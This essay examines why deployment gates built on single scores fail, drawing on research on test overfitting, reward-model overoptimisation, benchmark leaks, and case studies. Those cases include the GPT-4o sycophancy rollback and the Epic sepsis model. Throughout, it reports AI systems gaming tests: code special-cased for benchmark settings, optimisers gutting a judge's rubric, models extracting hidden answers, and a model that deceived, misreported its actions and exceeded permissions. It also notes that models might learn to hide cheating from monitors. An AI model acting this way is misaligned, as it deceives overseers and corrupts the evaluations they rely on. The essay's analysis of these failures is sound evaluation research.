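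The post concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, and only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers discard each model that fails and train a new one with another random idea until one passes, that model still has a 50% chance of being aligned.

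Suppose they instead train the model to pass the test, and every misaligned model that fails is a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that adjustment, leaving the chance that the model is aligned at 10%. The post presents the 50% as a mathematical consequence of the set-up and the 10% as an intuition, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

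The post also gives the example of Alice, who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. She asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence. The first person to see it can look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

Testing helps much less if good models are rare or the test is poor. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Retrying also costs money. In the original example, 18% of models pass, so the developers would need to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

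A commenter objects that the ideas may not succeed or fail independently. Suppose there's an even chance that none of the ideas works or that each works 20% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who retry until something passes will eventually get a pass even if none of their ideas works, so their overall chance of ending with an aligned model falls to 35%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it's aligned is only about 19%, because ten failures make it likely that none of the ideas works. For the same reason, an F1 of 0.80 on the eleventh attempt is weaker evidence than 0.80 on the first, and whoever approves a release needs to know how many attempts came before it.

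A long reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, attacks the assumption that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that the ratio falls to 1 and the test becomes useless. If the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers are still better off, because a model they deploy has a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. If it raises the share only to 30%, they should have kept the test out of training.

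The reply seems right that no general rule favours either method. Worked examples of good escalation are close to what escalation F1 measures, and few teams would refuse to train on them. But the original post is right that training on a test usually makes the test less informative, even if the agent improves.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows how selection can work when companies have a strong interest in the score. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

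Singh and colleagues and LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disagree about how much testing many variants raises the best score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points, though their summary of findings still gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's variance was an arbitrary choice. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

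The difference in variance accounts for most of the gap. On average, the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 lies 2.25 above it. A gain of 50 points from 20 draws therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while LMArena's figure implies about 5. Unlike LMArena's figure, the simulated gain can also include real differences in quality between variants, and LMArena considers it good if a company finds its best model this way.

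Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena answers that the difference is ordinary noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. That's correct, but a company exploits such noise when it keeps its best score. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

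LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so luck in the early votes averages out. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. A deployment gate with a fixed set of cases has no such correction, so an agent that scored 0.80 by luck keeps that score until somebody tests it on new cases.

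Training on similar data had a much larger effect than selection in another of Singh and colleagues' experiments. They raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts whose results correlate closely with the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The ArenaHard gain is worth about 200 points on the scale used for chess ratings, more than either side's estimate for selection. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

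### When harder selection starts to hurt

The arithmetic of lucky passes shows how far a score can exceed an agent's true quality, but not when quality begins to fall as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for individual answers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a large reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They called it the gold model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgments.

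The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which is pure selection. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the change in the gold score followed

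gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the chosen answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n this divergence has an exact formula:

d² = log n − (n − 1) / n

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the gold score gains 0.64 from choosing among 4 answers and 1.00 from choosing among about 150, but only 0.66 from choosing among 60,000. The researchers fitted their formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000.

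Selection alone moves outputs away from the original model slowly, because the divergence, d², grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of answers. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it from about 6 to 10. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a team can move the model much further with the same effort.

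But at the same proxy score, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n at first and later reached a higher peak. The paper also warns against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a small, well-aimed change to a model can affect its score far more than a large one. The experiments used old models from the GPT-3 family and a reward model in place of human judges, so the shapes of the curves matter more than any particular number.

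In milder cases, choosing by a metric may do no harm but still achieve little. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider adequate. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

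The reason is that the overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts. GPT-5's scores matched the reference scores on which prompts tended to get poor answers, but this doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, its choices achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and stricter tests with four answers didn't always show such gains.

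Escalation F1 could mislead a team in the same way. It might reliably separate good agents from terrible ones but still be nearly useless for choosing among 20 similar variants. However, Landesberg studied a single round of choosing and didn't test what happens when a team keeps optimising against the judge.

### Selection that learns from its scores

Few teams draw variants at random, as the LessWrong post acknowledges. They usually build the next attempt on what scored well. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied a search of this kind, in which language models tried to make short programs for a graphics chip run faster. In each round, a model saw the current program and detailed results from a few test settings, then proposed a revision. The search kept the revision only if it scored better. Nobody trained the models during the search or told them to exploit the test.

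The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the originals. Gallego then ran each one once in a setting the search had not measured. Sixteen, or 30%, failed to keep a 5% gain. Ten of these were slower than the program they replaced, and two gave wrong results.

Gallego's audit attributes nine of the 16 failures to programs tuned for the test's settings, often with special code that recognised them. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one with a fast path for settings described in its notes as "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the test settings and 0.90 times as fast in the new setting. In another program by the same model, the gain depended on how the code compiled in the measured mode, and the program ran at about a third of the original's speed in the other mode. The model's recorded reasoning never mentioned the other mode, so a reviewer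 looking only for signs of intent would have missed the problem.

The 30% leaves out some gaming. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the final setting, and four programs contained special code for it. Those four passed the final check, so they count as successes. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared.

Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the final setting left no room for a gain, and 37 of the 53 programs stayed faster. The experiments used a single type of chip, but they still show that a team can end up with behaviour fitted to its test without training a model on the score. A language model that rewrites an agent's instructions after each failed test could produce a similar fit by adding rules for the exact claims in the test set.

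Feedback makes such a difference because a team can combine what it learns from many weak attempts. Suppose somebody submits 500 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will get about 51.5% right. If they instead reverse all the answers in each set that scored below half, then take a majority vote across all 500 sets, the combined answers will get about 57% right. On new questions, both would get 50%. Gallego proves that this inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/N), where k is the number of one-bit comparisons used in the search and N is the number of test cases. Keeping only the best random set gains far less from extra attempts.

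A search can also exploit faults in the test that nobody knew about. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrites instructions and another judges the results. In one case, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, the software filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell to 0.92. The system adopted the placeholder as its best version of the guide.

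In another of Wahi's cases, agents passed 100% of a test by reading stored answers, although their real pass rate was 68%. In a third, the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label. This single-author field report covers small tests of 9 to 100 cases each, so it can't establish how common such failures are. It does show why averaging over more rounds doesn't remove them. The search keeps any change that raises the score, even when the gain comes from a fault in the test.

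### Why heavily reused test sets held up

Repeated testing can't always be so damaging, or the most popular benchmarks would have become useless long ago. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, competitors can submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test that the organisers use only once decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had claimed that Kaggle contests frequently revealed significant overfitting.

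Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes.

The pattern across models suggests that something other than a decade of overfitting caused these drops. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose more. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from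 their pool of candidates, models scored almost the same as on the original ImageNet test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes the drops largely to this change in the data.

The result is less reassuring for a deployment gate than for a ranking. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones. It still ranked among the best on the new images, but with a threshold of 80% it would have passed the first test and failed the second, even though the two test sets were built in nearly the same way. An organisation that relies on a fixed threshold therefore has to worry about how the test cases were chosen, even if its team has hardly reused them.

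The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this difference between rankings and scores central to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. The ranking of models on ImageNet carries over well to many other datasets, even to ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. The accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets. Statisticians would have kept the test sets locked away, and Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

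The similarity between models is one explanation. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives another, that a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit. In a yes-or-no test, a wrong answer reveals the right one, whereas a wrong guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes leaves 999 possibilities. A test of whether a system escalates a case or handles it alone has only two possible answers, so it lacks this protection.

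Ordinary tuning also sometimes does damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches over a model's training settings. About 40% of them showed overtuning, meaning they ended with settings that did worse on new data than settings they had already found. The risk is therefore far from negligible even when no language model is searching for shortcuts.

Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to today's language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so outsiders can't be sure which test questions the models have seen. Many current benchmarks combine scores from many tasks, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the ranking of the top models. Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own output.

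*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) weakens another common explanation, that reuse is safe when developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. It proves that for benchmarks with many criteria, the number of test cases needed for valid scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately the best. With 100 times as many submissions, a benchmark needs about ten times as many cases. The paper tests the danger by attacking four language-model benchmarks. The attack submits programs that randomly send each prompt to one of two models, then combines the programs by majority vote, much as in the example with 500 sets of random answers.

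## What happened when systems with good scores failed in use?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, simulations and leaderboards. A few organisations and outside researchers have also described real failures in enough detail to show what was measured beforehand and what the measurement missed. None of these accounts involves an organisation that let one number alone decide deployment, as in the running example. But they do show people giving good scores more weight than other evidence, or failing to see that they needed other evidence because the scores were good.

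### A ChatGPT that agreed too much

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days the company withdrew the update for being sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had reviewed the update.

OpenAI checked the model in four ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the company treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model was. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for it. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they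 used the product.

The updated model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

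No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Measuring it was possible, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public datasets for the purpose.

The problem became obvious as soon as the model reached all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time. According to Georgetown Law, one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process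 that took about 24 hours.

The scores used to decide on deployment failed because they left out sycophancy. The update also made user feedback a training target by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

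The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it counted the same kind of rating as the training did. If a model learns to earn thumbs-ups by agreeing, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. The team in the running example would make the same mistake if it trained its agent to win reviewers' approval and then asked the reviewers whether they approved. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI published no breakdown and names fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations as other possible contributors.

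Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but combining them seems to have caused the problem. Several changes might each make a model more agreeable by an amount too small to notice, and together make it intolerably agreeable.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good, and it planned an early trial for volunteers. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

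In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. Before release, the value of testers' feeling that an update is slightly off depends on how often they feel the same about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure. If they feel this way about half of all updates, the feeling is weak evidence of a problem with any one of them.

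A sycophancy score gives evaluators a way to check a vague concern, but it is also a proxy. Georgetown Law reports warnings that the April update was an unusually obvious example of sycophancy and that models may become sycophantic in ways that are harder to detect. A model could then do well on the new test and still flatter people.

### A sepsis alert that hospitals hadn't checked

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. A hospital can set an alert for any patient whose score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health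 systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Researchers usually judge sepsis models by the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, which they call "substantially worse" than the developer's figure. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model failed to identify two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

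The disagreement was largely about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and an alert helps only if it comes early enough.

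The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the patient's risk score could rise because of that suspicion. This would improve the AUC without helping the patient. Wong and colleagues list both the labels and the antibiotics among the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's. These faults were there from the start, and the studies contain no evidence that anyone had made the AUC a worse measure by optimizing for it.

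*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from later tests of the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Results elsewhere, good or bad, therefore gave a hospital little indication of how well the model would work for its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains it on local data, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues then examined 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first version and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second, so this time the results were consistent with Epic's own.

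To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, per hospital visit | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Alerts to check for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
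| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because only 1.8% of its patients developed sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. Precision depends on prevalence, as it did for system A, but AUC doesn't. A hospital that chose a model by AUC alone would not know how many false alarms its nurses would face. The hospitals' thresholds also differ too much for one to safely copy another's.

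The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining sepsis cases means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The better label still misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because it counts only those who received cultures and antibiotics. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not study whether fewer patients died, which was presumably the hospitals' goal.

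By August 2025, the second version was making live predictions in 731 hospitals. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, four years after the study found that its AUC was 0.63.

### An empty script that beat the agent

Some scores do not measure the work at all. EPAM Systems, a software company, built an AI agent that translates code written for Oracle databases into code for PostgreSQL, another database system. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested it. One headline metric was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. Another, behavioural fidelity, compared the translated code's observable behaviour with that of the original running on Oracle. The tests ran on EPAM's own test system, not in a deployment, but the team used such scores to judge its agent and prompts.

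The researchers then scored an agent that does nothing, and its empty script scored better than the real agent on every headline metric they had published.

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty script scored higher on fidelity than the real agent, because the scoring software gave two empty records a similarity of 1. Oracle raised no error on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, and an empty script raises none either, so the script got 11 exact matches and an average fidelity of 0.55. The agent tried to translate the code and introduced errors, so it got one exact match and an average of about 0.15.

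Acceptance by PostgreSQL was a weak measure for a different reason. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking whether the things its body refers to exist, so about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing. An agent could raise its score by wrapping more statements in functions, and this explained the difference in score between two early versions of the agent's prompt.

Both metrics were faulty from the start, but figures from one round of fixes suggest that aiming at acceptance would also have made it a less reliable metric. Before the fixes, PostgreSQL accepted 93 translations, of which 9 were wrong when checked against Oracle's output. Afterwards it accepted 114, of which 25 were wrong. A team that looked only at acceptance would have seen a gain of 21, about four times the gain in correct translations, which rose from 84 to 89.

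An improvement to the agent also lowered its score. When the researchers taught it how Oracle handles a certain kind of query, the number of accepted translations fell. Two translations that had silently returned an empty value now raised an error, as Oracle does.

In response, the team ran the translations and compared their results with Oracle's real output. It also tested each fix against predictions it had written in advance. The number of demonstrably correct translations rose from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224 in about four weeks. Repairs to the test software account for much of that rise, and two runs of the same version could differ by about 10 translations. The team also adopted the do-nothing agent as a routine check.

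A related experiment tested whether the agent learned from experience. Giving it a memory of earlier translations raised its score for similarity to the reference answers by a small but measurable 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 72% of the test cases shared their reference answer with a training case, and on the rest the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training case scored 0.222, higher than the best AI system's 0.163. The researchers had checked for leaks between training and test data, but their checks missed the shared answers because they compared only the questions.

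### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had engineers remove bad problems from an older benchmark. Developers then reported scores on it for nearly every major model. OpenAI also used such results under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

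Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

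In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function by a name that programmers could only guess, which made many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If the others are sound, a model that solved everything correctly but knew nothing about the hidden tests would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, and further gains would increasingly have required knowledge of the hidden tests, which the models shouldn't have had.

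OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce parts of the problems or the original solutions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash recited one task and its solution when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible, and its recorded reasoning for one of them referred to release notes that revealed what the tests required.

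SWE-bench Verified therefore failed in both ways. The bad tests were there from the start, and three reviewers per problem had missed them. The leaks made the benchmark less reliable over time. They could happen without anyone targeting the benchmark, because its problems come from public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best models' score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the problems broken, and a review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

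The top pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 problems solved, but by the lower count of broken problems only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. For others, the model must have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out. Broken problems can therefore raise or lower a score, and it's hard to say whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

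OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, which is a reason to want an independent audit as well. But it published examples that others can check, and it criticised one benchmark it had helped build and another it had recommended.

### One model with three different scores

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

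The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But METR considers none of its three figures, which range from 11 to 270 hours, a robust measurement. The model's behavior was the same in all three, so if deployment had required a score within that range, the decision would have depended on how cheating was scored.

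How cheating should be scored also depends on what the score is used to decide. A company that wants a useful agent should count cheating as failure. But a safety threshold is supposed to catch models that are too capable, and a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every such attempt as failure could make the model look safer than it is. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified carry a similar risk because they reject correct work.

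METR fell back on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches this kind of misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. If developers train against whatever they detect, the rate becomes harder to interpret, because Goodhart's law applies to measures of misbehaviour too.

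### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was the opposite of its decision in April 2025. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking with the user.

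Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says that the model had largely overcome the "laziness" of earlier models. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further.

OpenAI had promised this in 2025, when it said that behaviour, including deception, could block a launch even if other results looked good. But the new process may not explain the decision, because OpenAI was also under pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, Florida's attorney general was suing it, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the same week. The press reports include neither the model's scores nor the threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether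 OpenAI applied a fixed rule or made a judgment.

No one can tell whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was the right decision, because nobody outside OpenAI has used it. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, users reported what it did to them. Wrongly holding back a good system leaves even less of a record than releasing a bad one. Similarly, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released.

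### How often do gates fail?

These cases can't show how often systems with good scores fail, because people write about failures and rarely about releases that went as expected. Suppose 5 systems failed badly in public in a year. The failure rate would be 5% if 100 systems had passed their gates and 0.05% if 10,000 had, and someone reading only about the failures couldn't tell which. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and withdrew the April 2025 update, but one company's updates to one product are far too few to estimate a rate.

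The known failures are also unlikely to be typical. Flattery is easy to notice, and millions of people had the chance to notice it. Researchers found the sepsis model's misses three years after its release, and only because they could compare its scores with hospital records. Missed escalations usually come to light only through a complaint or an appeal, so they could be common and still hardly appear in the published record. A collection of post-mortems therefore probably overstates how often gates miss conspicuous failures, and may understate how often they miss quiet ones.

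A fair estimate would need a list of systems made before anyone knew how they turned out, and a follow-up of every one. The list should include systems rejected for their scores, which an organisation can run in the background without acting on their output. Wong and colleagues did something close to this for a single product. The four health systems in their study kept calculating the old sepsis score in the background after switching to the new one for alerts, which let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients.

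## Should one number decide, or several?

Single scores fail in ways that seem to justify basing deployment decisions on several measures. Adding measures also has drawbacks, and there are good reasons to use only one.

One number lets a team work faster. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) compares a classifier with 95% precision and 90% recall to another with 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is obviously better, but their F1 scores are 92.4% and 91.0%, so a team that has agreed to use F1 can keep the first and move on to its next idea. A number can also show gains that people would miss. Someone trying out a product may not notice that its accuracy has risen from 95.0% to 95.1%, yet Ng says a lot of progress consists of dozens of such steps.

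Agreeing on one number in advance also stops a team from picking whichever result looks best. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to improve, so a team will often have a disappointing result and a motive to look for a better one. Suppose a change has no effect, and the team tracks eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the team can choose its measure after seeing the results, the chance that it will have at least one improvement to report is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

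Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* quotes another argument from Kohavi and his co-authors, that a single metric makes an organisation settle its trade-offs once instead of in every experiment. If staff haven't agreed how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed benefit claim, they will reargue the question with each new version of the agent, and their answers may depend on which version they like.

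The argument about speed applies mainly to development. A team may choose between hundreds of variants, but it makes few release decisions and can spend a day on each. The other two arguments do apply to a deployment gate, but they only require the organisation to fix its rule in advance, and that rule can contain several numbers.

Ng also keeps some metrics separate. In another of his examples, three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 92% and 95% and take 80, 95 and 1,500 milliseconds to run, respectively. Ng thinks it unnatural to combine accuracy and speed in a formula, so he sets a limit of 100 milliseconds and picks the most accurate classifier within it, the one with 92%. He calls running time a "satisficing" metric, because it only has to be good enough, and accuracy the "optimizing" metric. For a device that wakes up when it hears its name, he suggests minimising how often it fails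 to wake, as long as it wakes by mistake at most once every 24 hours.

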